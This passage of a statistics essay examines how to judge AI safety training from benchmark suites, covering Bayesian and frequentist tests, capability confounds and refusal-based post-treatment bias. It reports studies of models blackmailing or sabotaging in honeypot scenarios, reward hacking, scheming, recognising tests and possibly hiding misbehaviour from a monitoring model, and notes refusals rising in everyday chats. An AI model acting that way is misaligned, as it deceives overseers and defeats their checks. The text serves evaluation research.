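Effects can also fade as tasks become less like the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on data that included synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. They asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented scenarios. The rate of bad choices fell from 45% to 9% on questions whose scenarios the documents had covered, and from 40% to 6% on questions from a textbook, which the documents had not covered. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the covered questions but had no effect on the textbook questions.

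The two gains from the good documents, 36 and 34 points, are almost equal, so a hierarchical model fitted to them would estimate a very small tau. With only two tasks, the prediction interval would still be wide, from about 13 to 57 points, but it would exclude zero. However, both sets contain multiple-choice questions about similar dilemmas.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the idea on less similar tasks. The researchers used documents from the same collection in *midtraining*, a stage between initial and later training. One model about the size of o4-mini read documents about well-behaved AI, another read documents about badly behaved AI, and a third skipped the stage. All three then had the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

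| Type of evaluation | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues | The good documents did best and the bad ones worst, with smaller differences than in the original study |
| Chat | The two kinds of document gave similar scores on all but two evaluations, and both did at least as well as no documents |
| Agentic tasks | No significant difference on average among the three models |

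On the two chat evaluations where the documents differed, models trained on the good documents did better on a test of whether a model would resort to blackmail, while those trained on the bad ones did better on a test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment at all, whether the AI in the story behaves well or badly, may make the subject more prominent to a model. Comparing the models trained on good documents only with the untreated baseline would have made the chat gains look like a benefit of the good examples.

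Tice and colleagues may still be right about their own models, which were smaller and had different later training. But the experiment shows why a prediction interval covers only tasks of the same kind as those in the suite. If an effect shrinks with distance from the training data, the tasks are not exchangeable, and a suite of tasks close to that data will give too high a mean and too small a tau. An analyst can include distance as a predictor, for example by rating each benchmark as near, middling or far before seeing any scores, and then estimating a separate mean for each rating. This works only if the suite contains enough distant tasks to estimate their mean.

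## Bayesian tests and the case for and against them

Unlike the p-values in the earlier sections, a Bayesian comparison gives the probability that an intervention works, as long as the analyst supplies a prior. It usually reports the probabilities that the intervention is better than the baseline, practically equivalent to it, and worse.

### Better, equivalent or worse

The analyst first chooses a *region of practical equivalence*, a range of effects around zero judged too small to matter. The probability of equivalence is the share of the posterior distribution inside that region. The shares above and below it are the probabilities that training makes results better and worse, respectively.

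The width of the region can decide the verdict. The earlier OpenAI result on instruction-following, a gain of 1.2 points with a 95% interval from −3.5 to +5.9, is an example. With a flat prior, which treats all effect sizes as equally plausible, the probabilities are:

| Region | Better | Equivalent | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 point | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| ±3 points | 23% | 73% | 4% |

The most probable verdict changes from "better" to "equivalent", although the data are the same. None of these figures reaches 95%, a common threshold for announcing a verdict.

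*Time for a change*, the tutorial by Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and Zaffalon, uses a region of ±1 point for classifier accuracy. That would be too wide for many safety benchmarks. If a model's refusal rate on dangerous requests falls by one point, from 99.5% to 98.5%, the number of dangerous answers triples. A team should therefore set the region for each kind of benchmark before seeing the scores.

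The 95% threshold also depends on how bad each mistake is. *Time for a change* derives it from a table that assigns a loss of 20 to a wrong verdict and 1 to no verdict, so a verdict is worth giving only if the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 20. A safety team's losses may be very different. If missing a harm is 100 times as bad as rerunning a benchmark unnecessarily, the team should rerun it whenever the probability of harm is above 1%.

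### The Bayesian sign test

For a whole suite, the simplest Bayesian test counts benchmarks, like the ordinary sign test. *Time for a change* lists the differences in accuracy between two classifiers, naive Bayes and a more elaborate relative called AODE, on 54 data sets. AODE was ahead on 44, naive Bayes on 8, and they tied on 2. With a region of ±1 point, the test works like this:

1. Sort the differences into three groups. AODE is better by more than a point on 24 data sets, naive Bayes is better by more than a point on 3, and the other 27 are within a point.
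2. Add the prior, which acts like a small imaginary result. The tutorial uses half a data set with a difference of zero, so the middle group grows to 27.5.
3. Draw plausible shares for the wider population of data sets from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which generates sets of shares that add up to 100%. One draw might be 47% AODE, 48% equivalent and 5% naive Bayes. Larger counts make the draws vary less.
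4. Repeat this thousands of times and record how often each outcome has the largest share.

Equivalence has the largest share in about 69% of draws and AODE in about 31%. With a region of ±3 points, the groups contain 13, 1 and 40 data sets, and equivalence has the largest share in more than 99.9% of draws. With no region, AODE has the largest share in more than 99.9% of draws.

The 99.9% is the probability that equivalence is the most common outcome, not the share of data sets on which the classifiers are equivalent. They differed by more than 3 points on 14 of the 54 data sets, once by 16.9. A high probability can also hide a serious harm. In the earlier example with nine small gains and one loss of 25 points, a region of ±3 correctly gives a 99.9% probability that equivalence is the most common outcome, but this doesn't mean that the intervention is harmless.

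### The Bayesian signed-rank test

The signed-rank version takes some account of the size of the differences. Its prior is a *Dirichlet process*, which covers the whole distribution of effects instead of three shares. The test gives a random weight to each observed difference and to the imaginary result from the prior, and the weights add up to 1. Each set of weights describes a possible population in which some of the observed results are more common than in the suite and others are rarer.

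For each such population, the test calculates how often the average of two randomly drawn results would fall above, inside or below the region, and records which outcome is most common. With equal weights on the 54 data sets, 58% of these averages favor AODE by more than a point, compared with 44% of the individual data sets. The share rises because most of the large differences favor AODE, and the average of a large and a small difference is often outside the region.

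The published probability that AODE is practically better is 90%, calculated across 150,000 sets of weights. The sign test gives 31% for the same data and region. The first row below is for the mean difference, calculated with a flat prior.

| What the probability is about | AODE better, ±1 | Equivalent, ±1 | AODE better, ±3 | Equivalent, ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mean difference | 97% | 3% | 1% | 99% |
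| Averages of two data sets (signed-rank) | 90% | 10% | under 1% | over 99% |
| Single data sets (sign) | 31% | 69% | under 1% | over 99% |

AODE's mean advantage is 1.9 points, outside the ±1 region, but its median advantage is 0.7 points, inside it. So AODE is clearly better on average, but choosing it makes little practical difference on a typical data set. The average may matter most to someone who will use a method on many tasks, while someone with one task in mind should care more about the single-task result.

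The documentation for *baycomp*, a software library for these tests, gives an example of the same kind of disagreement. The example compares naive Bayes with J48, a decision-tree program, using a region of ±1 point.

| Test | Naive Bayes better | Equivalent | J48 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Sign | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

Both tests favor J48, but a report that gave only "76%" would sound a good deal more confident than one that gave "60%".

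Unlike the ordinary Wilcoxon test, the Bayesian signed-rank test does not assume that the effects are symmetric, but it still doesn't test the mean. The earlier intervention gains 1 point on 90% of tasks and loses 9 on the rest, so its mean effect is zero. But about 81% of pairs contain two gains, so with 100 benchmarks and no region of practical equivalence, the test would give a probability close to 1 that the intervention is better. It also allows only populations made up of the observed effects and the imaginary one, so if the suite contains no severe failure, the test gives severe failures zero probability.

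### Several methods at once

Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, proposes a model for comparing more than two methods. Each method has an unknown merit, and the probability that method A beats method B on a data set is

a / (a + b),

where a and b are their merits. If a full intervention, a weaker version and the baseline had merits of 3, 2 and 1, the full version would beat the baseline on 75% of benchmarks and the weaker version on 60%. The analyst counts the wins for every pair, calculates a posterior for the merits, and reads off the probability that one method is better than another.

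Because the model uses only wins, it works with scores on different scales, and it can handle missing results. Wainer defines equivalence as a range of winning probabilities, such as 45% to 55%, which doesn't depend on the metric. The model also has a "local" region for a single data set, so a difference counts as a win only if it is large compared with the noise.

The model shares a flaw with mean ranks, though, because its comparison of two methods also depends on how each did against the others. When every method has a result on every benchmark and there are no ties, ordering methods by merit is the same as ordering them by mean rank. In an earlier example, a full intervention and a baseline each beat the other on 10 of 20 benchmarks, and four weaker versions of the intervention were also compared. Fitted to those results without a prior, the model estimates that the full intervention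 would beat the baseline on 87% of benchmarks. The estimate is this high because the full intervention beat the weaker versions every time, while the baseline beat them only half the time. For a safety team with one baseline, comparing each intervention directly with that baseline is safer.

### The argument against null hypothesis tests

Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon and Friedman tests in 2006. He was criticizing significance tests by 2008, and in 2017 *Time for a change*, which he co-wrote, urged machine learning researchers to abandon them. Frequentists have a reply to each of the paper's several premises.

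**Researchers want to know how probable a hypothesis is, and many mistake a p-value for that probability.** Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues (2019), in *Not All Claims are Created Equal*, surveyed 55 researchers in language processing. Of these, 86% were at least fairly confident that they could interpret p-values, but few answered a basic question about them correctly.

Frequentists can accept all of this and still object that a posterior probability is reliable only if the prior is reasonable, whereas a valid test at the 5% level gives a false positive at most 5% of the time when there is no effect, whatever anyone believed beforehand. Suppose 90% of the interventions a lab tries do nothing, and its tests detect 80% of those that work. If the lab uses a flat prior and announces success whenever the probability of a gain is above 95%, about 36% of its announcements will be wrong. A prior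 that reflected the lab's record of failure would fix this, but only if that record were known. Significance tests don't fix it either, because their 5% error rate applies to interventions that do nothing, not to announcements of success.

**With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.** No two models have exactly the same true score, so the usual null hypothesis of no difference is always false. On a hepatitis data set, naive Bayes and AODE differed by 0.2 points. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 repeated measurements and 0.048 with all 100, although nearly all of the posterior for the difference was within one point of zero.

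A frequentist can answer this objection by reporting a confidence interval, which shows that the effect is tiny, or by testing whether the effect exceeds a margin instead of zero. Much of what *Time for a change* presents as a Bayesian advantage comes from the margin. The paper reports 540 comparisons, each between two classifiers on one data set, and 199 of them were significant. With a 1-point margin, its Bayesian test confirmed a practical difference in 142 of the 199, declared 6 equivalent and left 51 undecided. But the test's prior makes the posterior numerically identical to the distribution in the frequentist t-test, so a frequentist who tested against the same margin would confirm the same 142.

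**A non-significant result does not show equality.** Two other data sets had similar p-values, 0.62 and 0.60. Practically all the measured differences in one were within a point of zero, but those in the other were much more spread out, so a difference of several points remained possible. Of the 341 non-significant comparisons, the Bayesian test showed equivalence in only 74.

Frequentists have *equivalence tests* for this. The analyst sets a margin and tries to reject two null hypotheses, that the true effect is at or below the negative margin and that it is at or above the positive one. Rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as finding the whole 90% confidence interval inside the margins. For OpenAI's instruction-following result, that interval runs from −2.7 to +5.1, so the test doesn't show equivalence within 3 points. The Bayesian probability of 73% doesn't show it either. Wainer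 notes that computer scientists seldom use equivalence tests, and this habit of testing only against zero should change.

**A p-value depends on when the researchers planned to stop sampling.** Stopping after 100 samples requires a different calculation from stopping as soon as the result looks clear. A posterior depends only on the data, the model and the prior, which can save money. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that uses the posterior to choose which prompt to run next when estimating how many prompts have a pass rate above a threshold. The algorithm needed 43% to 44% fewer answers on two benchmarks for agents, and less than half as many on a benchmark of preferences between two chat models. It offered little advantage on 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which produced the same refusal behavior.

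However, flexible stopping does affect error rates. Suppose an intervention has no effect, and a team checks a flat-prior posterior after each of five equal batches of data. If the team stops as soon as the probability of a gain, or of a loss, exceeds 97.5%, it will announce a difference that doesn't exist in about 14% of such experiments, compared with 5% if it checked only once. The posterior is still calculated correctly, but a regulator who cares about false announcements would want a stricter threshold, which frequentist methods for planned interim checks provide.

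### Which intervals work on small test sets

Simulations can settle part of this dispute, because they show how often each school's intervals contain the true value. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each simulated 200 tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The usual 95% interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, was too narrow. Even with 100 questions, it contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from resampling were also too narrow. The Bayesian interval with a uniform prior performed well, and so did the *Wilson interval*, a frequentist formula designed for proportions.

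The usual interval fails most obviously at a perfect score. If a model refuses all 20 dangerous requests, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals both start at about 84%.

There is a catch in the simulation. The true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. But safety teams often test models whose refusal rates are close to 100%. For a model that truly refuses 98% of requests, tested on ten, the coverage of each 95% interval is:

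| Interval | How often it contains 98% |
|---|---|
| Usual (±1.96 standard errors) | 18% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 82% |
| Wilson | 98% |

A single failure in ten puts the upper end of the Bayesian interval just below 98%, because the uniform prior gives such a high rate no more weight than any other.

For questions in related groups, only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every size in these simulations, though the data again came from that same model. Bowyer and colleagues reasonably argue that Bayesian methods are easier to extend to such cases, where good frequentist formulas may not exist.

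More recent simulations favor Bayesian methods for some kinds of data and frequentist methods for others. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduced evalstats, a software package that chooses a statistical method for the user. The package, released in September 2026, relies on simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items, including fixed success rates as extreme as 2% and 98%. For a single pass rate, two intervals were nearly tied. The frequentist Wilson interval had average coverage of 95.3% and a worst case of 91%, while the Bayesian Jeffreys interval had average coverage of 95.6% and a worst case of 89%. For paired pass-or-fail results, a frequentist formula called Bonett-Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. For paired ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, a Bayesian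 interval was better, and evalstats uses it by default.

Even so, Arawjo chose a frequentist framing for the package, mostly for practical reasons. Users find priors hard to construct, many Bayesian methods need more computation, some Bayesian intervals were wider than necessary, and many readers and reviewers expect frequentist results. Arawjo also grants that posterior probabilities are closer to what people think confidence intervals mean, and calls a Bayesian version an exciting direction for future work. This seems a sensible way to choose, because we can measure coverage and neither approach performs best on every kind of data.

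### When the two approaches agree

Bayesian and frequentist methods usually give almost the same numbers when the prior is weak, there is a moderate amount of data, and both address the same question. For the OpenAI intervention's 44 wins out of 53, a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior matches the ordinary confidence interval (71% to 91%) to the nearest percentage point. The posterior probability that the true share of wins is 50% or less is about 4 in 10 million, close to the one-sided p-value of 6 in 10 million.

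One-sided p-values also nearly match Bayesian probabilities in other comparisons. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues compared two question-answering systems that scored 72.4% and 68.9% on 2,376 questions. The one-sided p-value was 0.0037, and a Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior put the probability that the first system was truly better at 0.996, leaving a probability of 0.004 that it was not. *Time for a change* reports a two-sided Wilcoxon p-value of 0.463 for naive Bayes against J48. Half of that is 0.23, which is also the probability *baycomp* gives that naive Bayes is better.

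Telling a reader that a method is "76% likely to be better" conveys much the same evidence as reporting "not significant, p = 0.46", but the first phrasing encourages people to act on the evidence and the second to ignore it. Which response is wiser depends on the consequences of being wrong.

### What neither approach solves

The prior matters most when there are few benchmarks. Suppose a suite has five benchmarks, three with gains above the region and two inside it, and the prior counts as one imaginary benchmark. The sign test gives a 50% probability that gains are the most common outcome if the imaginary benchmark is inside the region, and 81% if it is a gain. With 30 gains and 20 equivalent results, the same change raises the probability only from 90% to 94%. In a similar check on 54 data sets, *Time for a change* moved the imaginary result from one extreme to the other, and the probability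 that J48 was better ranged from 73% to 80%. A frequentist test needs no prior, but five benchmarks give it too little data to establish much.

Like the ordinary sign and Wilcoxon tests, both Bayesian tests assume that the benchmarks are independent. For the OpenAI results, this assumption matters far more than the choice between Bayesian and ordinary tests. If the errors correlated at 0.107, the 44 wins would provide about as much evidence as 10 wins out of 12 on independent benchmarks, and the probability that the intervention wins on most evaluations would be about 99%. At a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much as 4 out of 5, and the probability would be about 90%. A Bayesian analyst can build assumptions about correlation into the model. For example, if luck in training shifts all of a model's scores together by a typical 3 points, the mean gain of 9.1 points has a 98%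 probability of being above zero and a 92% probability of being above 3 points. The 3-point shift is the invented figure from the first section.

A biased grader distorts Bayesian and frequentist results in the same way. Arawjo gives a real example in which six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics. The models' average scores had an agreement of 0.66 with human raters, where 1 is perfect, and many papers would have accepted that level. A standard test on the models' scores found a difference between topics, with a p-value of 0.0002. The human scores for the same essays showed no significant difference, with a p-value of 0.47. A flat-prior Bayesian analysis of the models' scores would have supported the false result just as strongly, because the bias can't be detected from those scores alone.

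The remedy is *prediction-powered inference*. Humans score a random sample of the items, and the analyst uses their scores to estimate the automated grader's errors, correct the result, and widen the margin of error to account for the correction's uncertainty. With 30 human-scored essays per topic, the p-value rose to 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples of essays, the difference was significant in 5% of them.

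## When winning on most benchmarks is good evidence

Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude from their 44 wins that the training "seemed to shift broader behavior". Getting from "it wins on most benchmarks" to "the training made the model safer" takes several premises, which papers rarely state:

1. The team did not choose the suite, or fit the training to it, in a way that favors the intervention.
2. The wins are separate pieces of evidence, not one result counted many times.
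3. The intervention caused the difference between the two models.
4. A higher score means safer behavior.
5. The losses are tolerable.

The tests in the earlier sections mainly check whether the wins could be due to chance. Whatever the p-value, the benchmark suite could still be slanted, the grader could reward the wrong thing, or one loss could be disastrous, so ruling out each of these problems requires separate evidence.

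### Tests that resemble the training

An intervention can do well on a suite of benchmarks simply because its training data resemble the tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case at Anthropic. The team wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in "honeypots", fictional scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to do something wrong. They tested it on three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average before the team fine-tuned it on several kinds of data.

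| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehavior on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with responses that avoid the bad action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

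The last two rows look equally good, but the two methods performed differently on the team's automated audit, which covers many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment there, and the model trained on giving advice did best. Either method would probably have won on every test in a suite of twenty honeypots, so the suite would not have revealed this difference.

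Kutasov and colleagues consider training so close to the test risky, because the model stops failing the test while most of the problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to be an example. Anthropic trained it on such scenarios, and it almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have the training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment. Passing the audit doesn't guarantee good behavior in real use either. Anthropic describes audits of this kind as only proxies for real-world misalignment, and in July 2026 its researchers published new cases of frontier models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

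The OpenAI study provides good evidence because scores improved on tests that seem unlike the training data. Training a model only on health conversations raised its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks from 0.136 to 0.400. In the reverse experiment, health scores still improved when the training data included no health or science conversations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues don't fully explain how they chose the evaluations. They mention 10 "retained" health and mental health evaluations, which implies that they dropped others. They also name more than 20 evaluations on other subjects but report 19 for the health-only model. The reasons are probably mundane, such as missing results. The full intervention's wins would fall to half of the total only if the team had left out 35 losses.

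It is more doubtful whether the 44 wins are separate pieces of evidence, since some of the evaluations share authors and all of them test the same two models. The earlier example of a grader that prefers longer answers is the extreme case, where a whole series of wins is evidence only that one model tends to write longer answers.

### What caused the gains

One experiment in the OpenAI paper shows how a comparison can fail to isolate the intervention. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice to see how far the bad behavior would spread. The score on general misalignment fell by 0.36 for the comparison model and by only 0.08 for the intervention model. But the comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning (RL), so the extra resistance might come from RL in general, as the team acknowledges.

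The main comparison is much better, because the two models differ in only 5% of their training data. But that 5% changed two things at once. The intervention model trained on conversations about difficult situations, and it was rewarded for good behavior in them.

The model with the ordinary helpfulness reward, mentioned earlier, trained on the same conversations, so it tests whether the conversations alone produced the gains. It had no significant gain on any of ten evaluations, while the full intervention improved significantly on seven, so the conversations alone evidently did little. The helpfulness model's lowest corrected p-value was at least 0.75. If the Benjamini-Hochberg correction covered just these ten tests, its lowest uncorrected p-value was at least 0.075 (0.75/10), so it would have had no significant gains even without the correction.

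The control has gaps, though. Five of the ten evaluations concern health or mental health, and none tests reward hacking or scheming, so the gain on impossible coding tasks, one of the largest in the study, has no such control. The rewards also differed in detail as well as in subject. The trait reward came with criteria written for each conversation, while the other was generic, and detailed criteria might make training more effective whatever they ask for. Training with equally detailed criteria for something harmless, such as clear writing, would test this.

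### More capable, or just safer?

The intervention model also became more capable. It improved in science and mathematics, as reported earlier, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, rose from 0.234 to 0.305. Jagadeesh and colleagues present these results as reassurance that the training did no damage. But greater capability could also explain some of the safety gains, because a more capable model may score higher on safety benchmarks without having better intentions.

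Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is. Their paper's title, *Safetywashing*, is their word for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. They used principal component analysis to combine the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score per model. Then they calculated the rank correlation between that score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, where a higher safety score always meant a safer model.

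| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |

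The capability benchmarks had a mean correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the top three safety benchmarks are at least as closely tied to capability as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would be closely tied to capability. For example, on BBQ, a test of social bias, scores on ambiguous questions correlated with capability at −0.37, while scores on questions with a clear answer correlated at 0.77.

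More recent work also finds that the relationship depends on the outcome. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks, the correlation with capability among about 20 models was 0.60 for task success but −0.44 for agentic misalignment. Capability can count against a model for good reason. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that evaluators might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 is unable to design a weapon.

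In the OpenAI study, the intervention model's better medical answers may come partly from better reasoning. But capability is a poor explanation for its gains on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, because the more capable models in Ren and colleagues' sample tended to do worse on both. Those gains are decent evidence that something besides capability contributed, although the correlations come from 2024 models and may have changed.

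Jagadeesh and colleagues adjusted for capability in their correlation analysis, but not when they estimated the intervention's effect. A rough adjustment is possible. Suppose that similar models score half a point higher on the medical question-answering test for each extra point on GPQA, a science test. The 4.7-point gain on GPQA would then account for about 2.4 points of the 7.8-point gain on the medical test. But if the training made the model more careful, and being careful improves both its science and its medical answers, this adjustment would remove part of the intervention's real effect.

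Publishing capability scores for the model trained with the generic helpfulness reward would be more informative. If that model gained as much in science and coding while its safety scores stayed flat, capability could hardly explain the safety gains on those ten evaluations.

### Refusals, and the trouble with leaving them out

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests but be useless. The OpenAI intervention moved the model some way in that direction, raising refusals from 13.2% to 23.9% across the alignment suite. A model should refuse many of those requests, but refusals also rose in everyday conversations, from 1.5% to 2.7%.

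On the requests that neither model refused, scores improved on 19 of 20 evaluations, 14 of them significantly. If all 7 gains on the trained traits were significant, as their size suggests, then 7 of the other 13 evaluations also improved significantly. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain all of the improvement, but the comparison is less reliable than it looks.

Social scientists call this problem *post-treatment bias*. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that researchers often distort their results by dropping observations based on something the treatment could have changed. Coppock (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers emailed election officials under white-sounding or Latino-sounding names. Officials answered 70.5% of the emails with white names and 64.8% of those with Latino names. The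 researchers also compared how friendly the replies were. But if the least friendly officials tend to ignore emails with Latino names, the replies to those emails will make officials look friendlier to Latino senders than they are.

The same can happen with refusals. Suppose a baseline answers all of 100 requests, and 60 of its answers are good. The intervention doesn't improve any answers. It only makes the model refuse half the time when it would otherwise have given a bad one, so the new model gives 60 good answers, 20 bad answers and 20 refusals. On the 80 requests that neither model refused, it scores 75%. The baseline's score on those 80 depends on why answers are bad:

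- If both models always fail on the same 40 hard requests, the refusals have removed 20 of those from the comparison. The baseline also scores 75% on the rest, and the comparison correctly shows no improvement in the answers.
- If bad answers occur at random, the remaining 80 requests are no easier than the others. The baseline scores about 60%, and the comparison shows a false gain of 15 points.

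Medical researchers face a harder version of this when some patients die before the end of a trial. They may want to compare only patients who would have survived under either treatment. *The estimands framework*, a guide to defining what a trial measures, calls this group a principal stratum. Nobody can observe the group directly, because each patient receives only one treatment. OpenAI's paired comparison avoids most of this problem because researchers can run two models on the same request. Chance variation in a model's answers to the same request remains a problem, and the paper doesn't report how large it is.

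Leaving out refusals can also hide a real benefit, because refusing is sometimes the best response. On Emotional Reliance, the restriction discards at least 40% of the requests. A better report would give the shares of good answers, bad answers and refusals across all requests in the suite. In the invented example, these are 60%, 40% and 0% for the baseline and 60%, 20% and 20% for the intervention model, which shows that bad answers halved and good answers stayed the same.

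### Models that recognize a test

Scores can also rise because a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or an evaluation. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, and 5.4% of real ones. When it wasn't asked, the model's reasoning included mentions of being evaluated in 27% of scheming tests, 1.2% of reward-hacking tests and 0.02% of real conversations.

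Recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. When OpenAI researchers trained models on invented documents about what graders reward, the models' honesty in alignment evaluations depended on what the documents had taught them. Some alignment training also at least doubled how often models recognized tests, according to a speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. An intervention could therefore win on most benchmarks in a suite partly by making a model better at recognizing tests.

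Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to rule this out with the 16 evaluations that use real production data. The intervention model won on 14 of them. Its mean gain on the 16 was 3.6 points, against about 11.5 on the other 37 (calculated from the overall mean of 9.1 as (53 × 9.1 − 16 × 3.6) / 37). We would expect such a gap if the model behaved better when it recognized a test, but the gap could also arise because models rarely misbehave in ordinary conversations, which leaves less to improve. Suppose an intervention halves misbehavior everywhere. On a test designed to provoke misbehavior, the rate might fall from 60% to 30%, a gain of 30 points. In real traffic it might fall from 4% to 2%, a gain of 2 points. The gap would be 28 points even if the model never recognized a test. The two sets of evaluations may also cover different subjects.

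So we can't use the gap to measure how much recognition contributes. But the 14 wins suggest that recognition isn't the whole explanation, since a model should rarely mistake real requests for a test. If the 16 results were independent, the one-sided p-value would be 0.002. To measure the effect of recognition, researchers could present the same requests in two forms, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like an ordinary conversation, and compare the gains.

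Real data can also mislead if it isn't a representative sample. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Production prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted the direction of the change in 7 cases, about as well as chance. New responses to a representative sample of conversations predicted it in 12. Some of the 16 evaluations use problems that users reported, so the mean gain across all 16 may differ from the gain a typical user would see.

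A model might also have learned to hide its misbehavior. The team checked whether a second model could still detect misbehavior by reading the first model's reasoning and actions. They multiplied the share of bad cases the second model caught by the share of good cases it cleared. This product rose on all three evaluations they tried (from 0.74 to 0.91 on anti-scheming, for example), which is evidence that the first model had not become better at hiding misbehavior.

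The same check shows how much a result can depend on scoring. On anti-scheming, the rate of misbehavior fell from 68.0% to 39.4%, but the score without refusals barely changed, from 0.549 to 0.551. On impossible coding tasks, misbehavior was almost unchanged, at 49.7% and 47.3%, but the score without refusals rose from 0.145 to 0.364. Refusals may explain some of the difference between the two measures on anti-scheming, but they hardly explain the coding result, because both models seldom refused those tasks.

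Disagreements like these seem to be common in safety testing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with the same capability label rank models consistently, while those with the same safety label do not. This makes safety benchmarks less redundant, which helps when counting wins, but it also means a win on a benchmark labeled "deception" may be weak evidence about deception elsewhere.

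### Three patterns of results

Whether losses are tolerable depends on what went wrong and how often it will happen. The three unnamed losses in the OpenAI study could be trivial or serious. The increase in refusals is easier to judge. A rise of 1.2 percentage points means 12,000 more refusals per million everyday conversations, some of them justified. A developer might well accept that in return for a large fall in deception, but not for an improvement of half a point.

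Three invented results show that the number of wins can be a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. The p-values come from a two-sided sign test that treats the benchmarks as independent.

| Pattern | Wins | p-value | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small gains and one grave loss | 19 of 20 | 0.00004 | +0.4 points |
| A few large gains from separate sources | 6 of 12 | 1 | +7.7 points |
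| Many gains within one family | 18 of 20 | 0.0004 | +6.0 points |

Safety training might improve a model's scores on nineteen benchmarks by an average of 2 points but lower its rate of refusing to help with weapons from 98% to 68%. The model would then give dangerous answers to 32 of every hundred such requests, up from 2. The small gains are probably real, but a developer should not consider this model safer. If a rerun confirms the loss, the team should not release the model, although the other results may justify looking for a version of the training without this fault.

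**A few large gains from separate sources.** Scores improve by 20 to 30 points on four benchmarks, which cover deception, reward hacking, medical errors and sycophancy and have different authors and graders. Of the other eight, two show small gains and six show small losses, with an average change of −1 point. Every result has a standard error of 2 points. This is the strongest evidence of the three, even though the sign test detects no effect because gains and losses are tied at six each. Each large gain is at least ten standard errors from zero, and no shared grader or set of items could have produced all four. Chance variation between training runs is also an unlikely explanation if it adds only about 4 points to a difference, as in the earlier examples. The intervention very probably reduces these four problems, but we don't know whether it helps with others. A second training run would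 be a sensible check before release.

Suppose fifteen sycophancy tests from the same team, all using the same grader, improve by an average of 8 points, while five tests on other subjects show three gains and two losses that average zero. If the sycophancy tests are counted as one result, there are 4 wins out of 6, with a p-value of 0.69 and a mean gain of 1.3 points. The training has probably reduced whatever that grader scores as sycophancy, which may be useful, but there is almost no evidence of a broader effect. One sycophancy test from other authors, with a different grader, would add more evidence than another fifteen from the same team.
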